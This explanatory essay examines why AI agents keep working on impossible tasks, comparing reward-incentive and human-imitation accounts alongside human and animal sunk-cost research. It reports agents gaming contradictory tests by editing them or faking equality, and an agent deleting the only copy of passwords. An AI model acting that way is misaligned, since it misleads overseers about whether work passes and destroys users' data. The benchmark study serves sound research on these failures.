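# Why AI agents persist when they should stop: shared incentives or imitation of human text

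## What are the two explanations, and what are they explaining?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a program that runs tests, and reading the results. Agents sometimes keep working after stopping has become the better choice, much as people keep spending money on failing projects. One explanation is that agents and people both earn rewards for finished results and not for stopping when they should, so both learn to keep going. The other is that language models reproduce the persistence found in the human writing they learned from.

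A small coding task shows the behaviour. A programmer asks an agent to write a function f and supplies tests for it. One test passes only if f(2) equals 4, and another passes only if f(2) equals 5. No honest function can pass both, and the contradiction is visible in the test file. The useful response is to point it out and stop. Instead, the agent submits a fix, reads the failure message and tries again, until it runs out of turns or finds a way to cheat.

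Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of several hundred tasks of this kind, by altering the tests in two existing coding benchmarks. They instructed agents to stop if the tests were flawed and explain the flaw. Agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback after each failure. They could pass only by cheating, such as by editing the tests or writing an object that compares as equal to everything. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the contradictory tasks drawn from real software repositories.

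That number comes from the main runs, which required agents to use a fixed number of turns, so an agent that noticed the contradiction had no way to stop. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging it for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Some of the OpenAI models' apparent persistence therefore came from having no way to stop. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

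Newer models differ too. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, ran seven such repository tasks and told the agents about the contradiction at the start. Claude Fable 5.1 escalated to a human in 6 of 6 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 7, and neither edited the tests. Under a different prompt, which told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, Fable escalated in none of 7 runs and tended to stop instead. Sol's low count isn't evidence of stubbornness, because each task also contained a real bug worth fixing, and Sol typically worked on the task and then stopped. We therefore need a definition of stubbornness that distinguishes it from useful work.

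### When continuing is a mistake

Excess persistence means continuing a task when, on the information available, stopping or changing course has the higher expected value. Take an agent with one last attempt left. Success is worth 1, the attempt succeeds with probability p, and it costs c. The agent could instead report failure, which means ending the task by saying truthfully that it is not done or cannot be done. That report has a value r, because the user can repair the tests or give the job to someone else. If a failed attempt forfeits r (a deadline passes, say), then trying is worth p − c and stopping is worth r. The agent should continue only if

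p − c > r.

With r = 0.2 and c = 0.05, the threshold is p = 0.25. An agent with a 40% chance of success should try, because trying is worth 0.35 and stopping is worth 0.20. If the chance is 10%, trying is worth only 0.05, so the agent should stop. When the tests contradict each other, p is zero for any honest fix, and each further submission lowers the expected payoff by 0.05.

The rule does not include effort already spent. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which derives a stopping rule for agents that acquire tools one at a time, proves that past cost cancels out because it lowers the payoffs of stopping and continuing by the same amount. The sunk cost effect is a greater willingness to continue because of time, money or effort that cannot be recovered. A related term, escalation of commitment, means putting more into a failing course of action, especially one the decision-maker chose.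 *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) recounts how organisational scholars have studied escalation in people since the late 1970s.

Long persistence can still be sensible. Suppose that after a failed attempt the agent can either try again or report failure and still receive r. One more try is then worth p + (1 − p)r − c, which is more than r whenever p is above c/(1 − r). With the same numbers, the threshold drops from 0.25 to 0.0625. An agent whose chance stays at 10% per attempt needs ten attempts on average, which subtract 0.5 from a success worth 1. Its expected net value is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.2 for stopping. About a third of such agents will fail ten times in a row and still be right to try an eleventh time.

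*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies the classical version of this problem to language models. In the Pandora's Box problem, a decision-maker pays to open boxes with uncertain rewards and keeps the best one found. The solution uses a "fair-cap value", the level at which the expected gain from opening one more box equals its cost. For an attempt that yields 1 or nothing, that level is 1 − c/p, or 0.5 in the example above. The agent should keep trying while its best result so far is worth less than this value.

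In real tasks p rarely stays constant, because each failure is evidence that the task may have no solution. Suppose the agent starts 90% confident that the task has a solution, and each attempt at a solvable task works 30% of the time. The first attempt then has a 27% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt falls to about 18% after five failures, 8% after nine, and 6.1% after ten, which is just under the 6.25% threshold. This agent should make ten attempts and then report failure. An eleventh attempt would be excess persistence, though it would look the same as the tenth to an observer.

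A step can also be worth taking for what it reveals. For example, reading the test file completes none of the task, but it may settle whether to continue. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares the loss from escalating now with the loss from one more step plus the expected loss from acting well from then on. A rule that considers only the next step misses the value of using what that step reveals to make later decisions.

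So a long run proves little by itself. To show excess persistence, a researcher has to know something about p, c and r, and the easiest way is to build tasks where p is zero. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this by removing tools that every successful run had used. The nine models they tested wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of the resulting tasks.

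### How a model comes to be an agent

Training starts with pretraining, which produces a base model by teaching it to predict a very large body of mostly human text, such as books, news, code and arguments on web forums. To predict a forum argument well, the model has to represent the people arguing to some extent, including their aims and temper. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses "persona" for a character, human or artificial, that a language model has learned to simulate in this way.

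Developers then train the base model further, largely on dialogues between a user and an assistant. Part of this training is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model attempts a task many times, and a grader scores each complete attempt, or rollout. In coding, the score can be an outcome-only reward, which depends only on whether the final result passes a check. A rollout that ends by truthfully reporting that the tests contradict each other then gets zero, the same as a rollout that fails.

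Under such a reward, reporting failure earns nothing, so r is zero. If the grader also doesn't penalize extra attempts, c is zero, and the stopping rule's condition for continuing, p − c > r, reduces to p > 0. During training, the agent therefore maximizes its reward by continuing to the last available turn, as long as it has any chance of success. This policy becomes excess persistence when the agent still follows it while working for users who pay for the computing time and would have valued an early report.

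### The two accounts

The shared-incentive account holds that agents and people persist because both are rewarded for finished results and not for stopping when they should. For this to explain agents' behavior, training tasks must give little or no reward for reporting failure, reinforcement learning must strengthen persistence as a result, and the habit must carry over to users' tasks. For it to explain people's behavior too, they must face similar incentives from their jobs and reputations.

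*Simulated Users & Sad AIs* explains the agent's side most clearly. A model in training that runs out of legitimate ideas could tell the user it is stuck, but if the training environment has no user and the grader cannot reward the admission, the model can earn reward only by continuing with the task. Across many such environments, it could learn never to stop. The essay's author calls this a guess and has no direct evidence on how well companies' training environments simulate users.

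On this account, excess persistence arises during reinforcement learning, so a base model should show little of it, and it should grow as training on finished results continues. The remedy is to reward truthful reports of failure and penalize wasted work. Training has to reward these reports late in a task as well as early. A developer might reward the model for saying that a file does not exist, which takes a minute to discover, but never include a task that turns out to be impossible only after millions of words of work. The essay's author expects such a model to report failure on short tasks but keep working on long ones.

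The imitation account holds that agents persist because they reproduce patterns of human persistence learned in pretraining. It builds on a general theory from Marks and colleagues, in which a language model learns many characters in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. For the imitation account to be right, human text must contain the pattern, either in records of people who carried on too long or in stories that praise them for it. The model must also learn the pattern, and the Assistant must keep it through later training.

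The evidence from Marks and colleagues includes behaviour that developers had no evident reason to train. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions get worse when it does. Rewarding good play would be unlikely to encourage this, so human text is the more likely source. But this evidence is about emotional language, and persistence could have a different origin. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

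If the imitation account is right, the pattern exists in the base model before any reward-based training, and a suitable prompt can bring it out. The remedy is then to change the text or the persona. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories of AI systems behaving admirably to the training data, which here might show an assistant giving up on a hopeless task and telling the user why. Because human text also contains plenty of engineers who close a ticket as unfixable, the account predicts that persistence will vary with the character the model simulates.

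The shared-incentive account does not require that agents want reward. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay about a common family of reinforcement learning methods, reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Training on rewards need not produce such an agent. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes reinforcement learning as a selection process that strengthens whatever internal patterns led to the rewarded behaviour. In a coding agent, the pattern might be a wish for reward, but it might just as easily be a fixed habit of running the tests again after each failure, or the character of a programmer who never quits. All of these could produce the same successful rollouts, and training would strengthen whichever one produced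 them.

Both explanations can be partly true of the same agent. Pretraining on human text could supply the character of a programmer who never quits, and reward could then increase that character's influence. *The behavioral selection model* treats pretraining as one source of a prior over what a model will learn. It predicts that imitation will matter less as developers apply more reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that pretraining still substantially influences current models.

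### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of this subject tend to combine three claims: that agents persist too long, that they resemble people in doing so, and that the resemblance has a particular cause. Evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports the results of repeating, with language models, an experiment designed to study the sunk cost fallacy. People in the original experiment held on to a goal long after it had stopped being the best one. Persistence was measured by the indifference point, the value of abandoning the goal at which a participant is equally likely to stay or leave. Anything above zero means staying too long. Most models differed from both the human average and the human spread. A model could score well above zero and still not persist the way people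 do.

Both accounts predict the ways agents resemble people, so we can't use the resemblance to choose between them. Some of the resemblance may not require either account. A sensible person and a sensible agent facing the same p, c and r will quit at the same moment because both follow the stopping rule.

The software that runs the model also affects how an agent behaves. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied a related failure, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by deleting the only copy of some passwords during a tidy-up. This differs from excess persistence because it can happen in the first minute of a task that is going well. But one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs depending on the framework that ran it, although its weights and training history were the same throughout. A framework can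 also stop an agent regardless of what the model would have done next. The controller in *GainCtrl* (2026) predicts how much more an attempt could gain and ends it once the prediction falls to a set threshold. Anyone comparing how long two agents persist therefore has to run both on the same software before attributing the difference to rewards or to text.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. If rewards produce the habit, editing the pretraining text leaves those rewards in place, and reinforcement learning can build the habit again. If the habit comes from the persona, new rewards on coding tasks may fix it in coding, but the same model may still persist too long in a negotiation or a literature search, which the new rewards didn't cover.

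Fixing the persistence does not show what caused it. Rewarding agents for reporting failure could suppress persistence that came entirely from human text. The stage of training at which persistence appears is better evidence, because a base model that persists too long cannot have learned this from its own reinforcement learning. This evidence is still not conclusive, because a new base model could pick up persistence by imitating older agents that learned it from rewards. As Marks and colleagues point out, pretraining data now includes text about earlier AI systems.

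## Why do people persist when they should stop?

The shared-incentive account covers people as well as agents. We can test it on people because psychologists have often studied human persistence in settings where nobody pays for a finished result. If people persist in those settings too, their current incentives can't be the only cause.

### Persistence without pay

One of the first experiments on escalation came close to these conditions. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play an executive of a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would receive $10 million for research, then read that it had done well or badly over the next five years. They then divided another $20 million between the divisions. The others made only the second decision, after reading that a different executive had made the first. Students who had picked a division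 that then declined gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the division that received the first grant got between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average.

A decline had much less effect on the students' decisions when someone else had made the first choice, so they were not simply following a rule that struggling divisions need more money. The company was imaginary and no student's income depended on it, which is evidence against pay as the immediate cause. But students playing an executive (a role researchers have since given to language models) may also imagine an executive's incentives, such as having to explain to a boss what happened to the first $10 million.

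People can persist with a project that someone else chose. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, told students that they ran an airline company that had invested $10 million in a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a faster and far more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last 10% of the budget. Another 60 students read about the same competitor but had not invested anything, and only 10 chose to spend $1 million on such a plane. When the story was about somebody else's company, 37 of 58 students wanted to finish the plane, and 2 of another 37 wanted to start one. Being in charge increased persistence, but most of the effect remained when students were not in charge.

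Those who had already invested were more optimistic. In a repeat of the experiment, they put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism caused the decision to continue or followed from it. If the optimism came first, some people may apply the stopping rule correctly and still go on too long because their estimate of p is too high.

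The same paper includes a field study, which is useful here because theatregoers have no manager to impress. Arkes and Blumer sold season tickets to the first 60 buyers at randomly assigned prices of $15, $13 or $8. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, and the two discount groups used 3.32 and 3.29. The evidence is fairly thin, because only 54 people remained in the final sample, the differences were barely significant on a one-tailed test, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 discount. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays.

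Another of their results is weaker evidence than it looks. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip, apparently because they had spent more on it. But when other students imagined winning a free choice between the two trips, 44 of 86 also chose the expensive one. They had spent nothing, so the price itself may explain much of the original result, perhaps because people read it as a sign of quality. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* argues more generally that different scenarios may prompt different motives, and that researchers have rarely tested whether the scenarios measure the same thing.

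*Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026) used real work instead. Participants decided whether to invest in "projects" by solving arithmetic problems. Each project had a stated 40%, 50% or 60% chance of success, regardless of their answers. Participants expected to earn $1 for each success among five projects drawn at random. Some projects turned out to need a second problem. In both experiments, with 36 and 89 participants, people were more willing to solve a problem to continue a project than to start one. When the second problem was hard, they were also more likely to continue if the first had been hard. The pay rule was the same in every condition, so it can't explain these differences. Earlier studies of mental effort had mixed results, including failed attempts to replicate a similar effect.

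### Causes that don't need a reward from others

In a meta-analysis, Sleesman and colleagues (2012) sorted the causes of escalation into four groups: project, psychological, social and structural. The useful distinction for the shared-incentive account is between causes that would affect a person deciding alone and those that depend on how other people reward the decision.

Self-justification fits Staw's result best. Stopping means admitting that the first decision was a mistake, and spending more postpones the admission. Arkes and Blumer proposed a related motive, the wish not to appear wasteful, which people can also feel about a decision that someone else made. In one of their questions, a person has cooked two identical TV dinners, bought for $3 and $5, and can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 one.

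The same motive can make people spend less. Arkes and Blumer asked students whether they would buy a bargain printing press from a bankrupt competitor. Of those told they had just bought delivery trucks, 77% said yes, but only 53% did when told they had just bought a different press, although the bargain would improve their printing by the same proportion. A sunk cost can therefore make people stick with an earlier purchase and refuse a better one.

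Researchers also explain the sunk cost effect by the way people experience losses. In prospect theory, a model of choice by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and each additional dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Arkes and Blumer illustrate this with an example adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man has a ticket to a football game, but there is a blizzard. Let L(x) be the pain of losing x dollars. Suppose that the blizzard is as bad as losing c dollars and that this exactly cancels the pleasure of the game, which is therefore worth L(c). If the ticket was free, he doesn't mind whether he goes. If he paid t dollars for it, staying home feels like −L(t) and going feels like L(c) − L(c + t). Going is better whenever

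L(c + t) < L(c) + L(t),

which holds if additional losses hurt less and less. For example, if L(x) is the square root of x and both amounts are $12, going feels like −1.4 and staying home like −3.5. According to prospect theory, people also give extra weight to a certain loss. This makes a small chance of rescuing a project more attractive than writing it off.

Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, represent the bias as an imaginary cost of quitting. A person who has already spent C acts as if quitting cost λC, where λ is the strength of the bias. If we add this to the stopping rule for a last attempt, the person continues when

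p − c > r − λC.

With r = 0.2, c = 0.05, λ = 1/3 and C = 0.3, the lowest acceptable chance of success falls from 25% to 15%.

Knowing about the bias does not remove it in this model. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs $3 and the second costs $4, so only the first is worth playing. A gambler with λ = 1/3 who loses the first round feels that quitting would cost $1, so they play the second round, which loses only 67 cents on average. A gambler who foresees playing again after a loss expects to lose 11 cents on average overall, so they refuse to play at all and miss the first round, which was worth playing.

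Being close to finishing could be a separate cause, but its effect is hard to distinguish from that of the amount spent. The airline that had invested $10 million had also completed 90% of its project. It often makes sense to finish a project that is nearly done, because little of the cost remains. To find a bias, a researcher has to compare projects with the same remaining cost and the same prospects.

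### What people gain by not quitting

In real organisations, the person deciding whether to continue a project usually has personal interests at stake. Suppose a manager will be promoted only if a product ships. Cancelling it may save the company a lot of money, but the manager gets none of that money and loses the promotion. The value of stopping, r, is therefore high for the company and zero or negative for the manager. The manager can gain by continuing even when the chance of success is far below the company's threshold, much as an agent can under an outcome-only reward.

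Many of the best-known examples come from organisations, so we can't assume they show a psychological bias. Arkes and Blumer quote two US senators who defended the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1981 because so much money had already gone into it, but they acknowledge that the senators may have had other motives. They also quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to get plants under construction before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop them once building had started. The essayist Gwern, in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, argues that the convincing cases are mostly organisational and probably have non-psychological causes such as competition.

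Quitting can also damage a reputation. *Sunk cost predictions as theory of mind* cites a 2022 finding by Dorison and colleagues that people put more trust in those who honour sunk costs. If coworkers and customers react this way, a person can benefit from finishing a bad project. Concern for reputation might also influence an unpaid student in a laboratory study, who has had years to learn how others treat people who give up.

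One experiment suggests that a target can discourage people from reporting failure even when no money depends on it. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) had participants make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. People who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than people who were told to do their best. This happened with and without a payment for reaching the goal, and the effect was strongest among those who fell just short. The experiment measured false reporting, which is different from excess persistence.

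Companies can try to change these incentives. CUHK Business School's *Why do we like to cling to failing plans?* recommends independent reviews and stopping points that managers set in advance. It gives the example of Google's Moonshot Factory, which tests the hardest part of a project first and celebrates ending promising ideas early. In the stopping rule, the celebration raises r for employees, and the early test improves their estimate of p before they have spent much. The article doesn't measure how well this works.

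### Persistence as a learned strategy

The experiments without pay don't fully rule out rewards as a cause of persistence, because rewards can also act through habits that people learned earlier. A student who persists in an unpaid experiment may be using a strategy that worked at school or in a job.

Kin-fai Wong and Jessica Kwong, two researchers in Hong Kong, have developed this idea, starting from a puzzle that Wong's university, HKUST (2019), calls the learning–escalation paradox. According to the law of effect, an old principle in learning research, people repeat actions that had good results and drop those that had bad ones. Negative feedback should therefore make people stop, but in escalation experiments it often makes them invest more.

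They answer that people also learn from the results of whole strategies. Suppose each attempt at something works 30% of the time. Someone who gives up after one failure succeeds 30% of the time, and someone who allows up to five attempts succeeds 83% of the time. If attempts take little time or effort, a person who has tried both strategies will come to prefer the second, even though most individual attempts fail. The person may then use the same strategy on a project that cannot succeed.

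Kwong and Wong tested this with three computer simulations, according to CUHK Business School. Each had 15,000 virtual participants who made 1,000 decisions. Participants became more tolerant of short-term failure as their capacity to plan and coordinate decisions grew, and less tolerant as it shrank. This roughly matched earlier studies, in which escalation increases from childhood into the teenage years and declines from young adulthood. The simulations show that learning from rewards could produce escalation, but not that people acquire it this way, since many other things also change with age.

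Some more direct evidence comes from pigeons. A preliminary test in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy in Pigeons* (2016) linked the fallacy to earlier experience in which more work had brought more food.

If Kwong and Wong are right, the shared-incentive account can explain why people persist without pay, but it becomes harder to test, because a defender can always attribute that persistence to earlier rewards. To test this version, a researcher would need to control what people, animals or agents learned beforehand.

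### When past costs are worth considering

Past spending sometimes carries information about the future. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, consider an investor who can't remember all the reasons for starting a project. A large past investment suggests that those reasons were good, so the investor may be right to continue because of it. In their experiment, people with full information were less willing to complete a project when its sunk costs were high. When Baliga and Ely limited participants' memory, high sunk costs made them more willing to complete it.

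Kleinberg and colleagues note that when nobody knows how long a project will take, the time already spent on it may indicate when it will finish. Arkes and Blumer discuss a passenger waiting for a bus. After a long wait, the bus may well be more likely to arrive soon, in which case the passenger shouldn't take a taxi yet. Gwern suggests that a reluctance to abandon things may also help people learn, because they give up less easily.

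These arguments work when past effort provides useful information or when taking it into account prevents a different mistake. They don't justify finishing the radar-invisible plane, because in the story a better one is already on the market. At most, they explain why people might have a general habit of honouring sunk costs and apply it where it does harm.

### Animals

Studies of other species can show which human causes of persistence are unnecessary. Sweis and colleagues (2018) reported the sunk cost effect in mice, rats and people on closely matched tasks. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) describes these tasks in detail. Rodents ran around a circuit of four "restaurants" with different flavours of food, and people clicked through four galleries of videos. At each stop, they learned how long they would have to wait for the reward,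 from 1 to 30 seconds. They could accept or skip the offer, and could still quit after accepting. In all three species, subjects with the same time left were less likely to quit if they had already waited longer. For example, a rat that had waited 15 seconds of a 25-second delay was less likely to quit than one that had waited 5 seconds of a 15-second delay, although both had 10 seconds left. Time spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no such effect.

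David Redish, a co-author of the 2018 study, told Scientific American that it was "one data point". *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) argues that the study may not show a sunk cost effect. A rat that accepts a 25-second delay is probably hungrier than one that accepts only 15 seconds, so it is more likely to stay for the last 10 seconds however long it has already waited. Ott and colleagues simulated a decision-maker whose willingness to wait varies at random and who quits whenever the time remaining exceeds that willingness. This rule ignores the time already waited, but the simulated choices showed the same pattern as the animals'.

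Redish and colleagues responded by making the simulated decision-maker accept every offer. The apparent sunk cost effect was at least as strong, and they concluded that selection does not cause it. But simulated decision-makers with little motivation could still quit soon after accepting, so those that remained after 15 seconds were still unusually willing. The researchers' comparison of the model with real animals is more persuasive. When the model matched the size of the sunk cost effect in mice and rats, it gave the wrong relationship between quitting and the time remaining. The model is therefore incomplete, but selection could still account for part of the result. Selection could also affect the arithmetic experiments by Bogdanov and colleagues, because only people who had agreed to the first problem reached the second.

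Experiments with monkeys avoid some of this difficulty, because the monkeys didn't know in advance how long a trial would last. In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, Watzek and Brosnan (2020) trained them to keep a cursor on a moving target in return for food. Half of the trials required 1 second of tracking, a quarter 5 seconds and a quarter 7, so a new trial took 3.5 seconds on average. A monkey that had tracked for 1 second without a reward could expect to need 5 more. It should have let the target go and started again, but the monkeys often carried on, especially the macaques. They gave up more often when the background changed colour after 1 second, and also as they gained experience. Uncertainty therefore explains some but not all of their persistence.

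The results for pigeons are similar. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* describes an experiment in which half of the trials required 10 pecks for food and the rest required 40, 80 or 160. The bird could peck another key at any time to start a new trial. Watzek and Brosnan report that pigeons and rats in such experiments kept going when a new trial would have been better. They did not do this when a colour change showed how much they had done, or when finishing required many more responses. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, mice often returned to a lever that needed an unreasonable number of presses and pressed it until they got the reward.

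These animals had no exposure to human text, no career, and no ability to justify a decision in words, so excess persistence requires none of these. Magalhães and White (2016) made a similar argument in a review of sunk cost research across species, noting that many of the usual explanations apply only to people. But the animals had all learned their tasks by receiving food when they finished, so past rewards could explain their persistence. A language model could still acquire the same habit from text.

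### How to tell the causes apart

Depending on the cause, different changes to a task should affect persistence. The table gives the expected effect of changing one factor while keeping the others as constant as possible.

| Cause | Having made the original choice | Amount already spent | Nearness to the goal | An audience | The pay rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Strong after a bad result | Some | None | Some | None |
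| Dislike of losses and waste | Weak | Strong | None | Some, if waste is visible | None |
| Pull of a nearly finished task | None | None | Strong | None | None |
| Reputation | Strong if others know who chose | Some if others know the amount | Weak | Strong | None |
| Pay only for finished results | None | None | Only by changing the cost or chance of finishing | None | Strong |
| Strategy learned from past rewards | None | Some if long efforts used to pay | Some if late efforts used to pay | None | Weak at first, stronger with experience |

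## Do AI agents persist as people do?

If agents persist for the same reasons as people, they should respond similarly when a researcher changes the task, for instance by changing who made the original choice. Researchers have given language models several of the experiments that psychologists ran on people. They have also measured how often agents continue tasks that cannot succeed, which shows how common the problem is but not whether it resembles human persistence.

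### How often agents continue impossible tasks

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a study in which they made tasks impossible by removing necessary tools. They used the successful runs of three strong models to choose which tools to remove, and produced 1,036 tasks. Two people checked 283 of these and confirmed that about 95% were impossible. In most of the other cases with a clear explanation, a remaining tool could do the same job as the removed one.

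Each model was prompted to judge first whether the available tools were enough, and to reply STOP if they were not. The false continue rate is the share of impossible tasks on which the model didn't stop. The table also gives the average number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) for each outcome.

| Model | False continue rate | Tokens when it stopped | Tokens when it continued |
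|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 1,300 | 6,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 1,700 | 3,900 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 44.7% | 2,700 | 7,200 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.9% | 3,600 | 9,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 3,000 | 8,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.4% | 3,800 | 10,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.8% | 2,400 | 8,700 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 61.1% | 2,500 | 8,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73.9% | 1,800 | 8,900 |

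On average, continuing used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping. A model wouldn't necessarily save that much by stopping more often, because the two averages come from different tasks, and the tasks on which a model fails to stop may be longer anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, continued on 99% of the tasks that simulate customer service for shops and airlines, but on 29% of a set of function-calling tasks.

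Few of these continuations involved prolonged effort, and no run lasted more than 10 turns. Cheng and colleagues also read 100 cases that they had counted as correct answers to impossible tasks, and in 91 the model had answered without calling any required tool. They suspect that the models had memorised answers from public datasets. The paper's counts of these "correct" answers are identical to its counts of false continuations, and some are too high to be right. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 17% of the original customer-service tasks but was counted as completing 106 of the 107 impossible ones. The 100 cases therefore probably represent false continuations in general. A model that answers from memory has broken the prompt's rule against doing so, but it has hardly persisted with a failing attempt.

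Models also recognise impossible tasks much more often when the setup makes them check. Qwen3.5-122B continued 57.8% of impossible tasks when it worked alone. When it worked as a planner and had to list the necessary capabilities before GPT-OSS-120B carried out the plan, the pair continued only 2.6%. The model was the same in both cases, so a fixed habit of persisting can't explain the higher figure. But the researchers tested these pairs only on impossible tasks, so we don't know how many possible tasks the planner would have refused.

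Reasoning before answering lowered the false continue rate by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest, which tended to suggest outside services for the user to try.

### Staw's experiment with a language model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Emilio Barkett, Olivia Long and Paul Kröger gave Staw's investment task to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI. As in the original study, the model either made both investments or made only the second, after a predecessor had made the first. The researchers ran 500 trials for each combination of who made the first investment and how it turned out.

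When the division that received the first investment had declined, o4-mini gave it an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million if the model had chosen it, and $5.18 million if the predecessor had. Staw found the reverse with students. When the division had done well, the model gave it more than $14 million in both conditions. The model mostly moved money to the division with better results, and it never gave more than $8 million to a declining division it had chosen itself.

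Who made the choice may explain little of the gap between $4.65 million and $5.18 million. Only the own-choice prompt included a warning that senior management was watching closely and that the model's job depended on sound judgment. That warning alone could have produced the gap by making o4-mini more cautious about a failing division. The model may also have recognised a famous experiment, although in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gpt-oss-120B showed no sunk cost effect whether or not the prompt named the experiment.

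In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. After a decline, it never endorsed a plan to reinvest in the same division. But it endorsed moving away from the declining division in only 12.6% of runs, compared with 85.8% for a successful division. These figures are hard to reconcile with the first study, in which the model favoured whichever division was doing better.

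The results change when two copies of the model discuss the decision. In the third study, each pair exchanged three rounds of messages. When one copy was the vice-president and the other an adviser, 46.2% of 249 pairs escalated, compared with 99.2% of 251 pairs when the copies were peers who decided jointly.

The study had no control group, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems that discussion makes models escalate. In every trial, the prompt made the agents responsible for a first investment that had gone badly. Without trials in which someone else had made that investment, or in which the division had prospered, we can't tell how much the earlier commitment mattered. The peers might also have reached near-unanimity because they readily agree with each other about almost anything.

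The published figures don't agree with each other either. Barkett and colleagues give the consumer products division's average share of the money as 0.462 with a vice-president and 0.992 with peers, the same numbers as the escalation rates. Those would average 0.728 overall, but the paper reports an overall share of 0.487. The two shares seem to be the escalation rates repeated by mistake, so we don't know how much money the peers gave the failing division.

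The fourth study left out the first decision. The prompt described a vice-president of finance who had championed a now-declining division for more than two decades. This character held stock options tied to the division, risked losing their reputation and job, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. Over 2,000 runs, o4-mini gave the division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

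The stock options give the character a financial reason to support the division, like the manager whose promotion depends on shipping a product. The model may just have worked out what would benefit this person. The researchers didn't test a version without the options or one with a neutral role, so we can't tell which pressure mattered. They compared the average with an even split, but in the first study o4-mini had given a failing division only about a quarter of the money, so the role may have had a larger effect than their comparison suggests.

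There is also less evidence than the number of runs suggests. Judging by the quartiles, at least a quarter of the runs gave exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter gave exactly 83.60%. The study shows that a prompt can get o4-mini to play someone who escalates, but not that the model escalates because of its own past decisions.

### Dead ends in a search task

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (November 2026), Xiao and Yu studied the question in tool use rather than business stories. They wrote 200 small collections of fictional documents, each with a question that an agent could answer by following a chain of four documents. In one collection, the agent has to find the organisation that the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. It can do so through the curator's delegation, but a route that starts with the organising committee never reaches the answer.

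Before the agent started, Xiao and Yu filled its history with ten searches along the dead-end route, formatted as its own tool calls and results. The agent could then make 12 new calls. In a control condition, the history had the same format and nearly the same length, but its searches returned unrelated documents from the same collection. Xiao and Yu counted the agent as having switched strategy if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the right route.

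With no history, all nine models switched every time. With the neutral history, eight still did, and Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of cases. The dead-end history lowered Qwen3-Next's rate by a further 63.5 percentage points, to 23.5%. It lowered the rates of seven other models by between 3.6 points (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 17.4 points (GLM-5), including 15.0 points for Claude Opus 5, and did not change MiniMax M2.5's rate. A dead end can therefore make an agent less likely to switch, but every model except Qwen3-Next still switched more than 80% of the time.

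Although Xiao and Yu based this test on sunk cost experiments, it doesn't isolate the effect of a sunk cost. Both histories contained ten past searches, and neither reduced the agent's 12 available calls. They differed because only one followed a route that the agent could continue.

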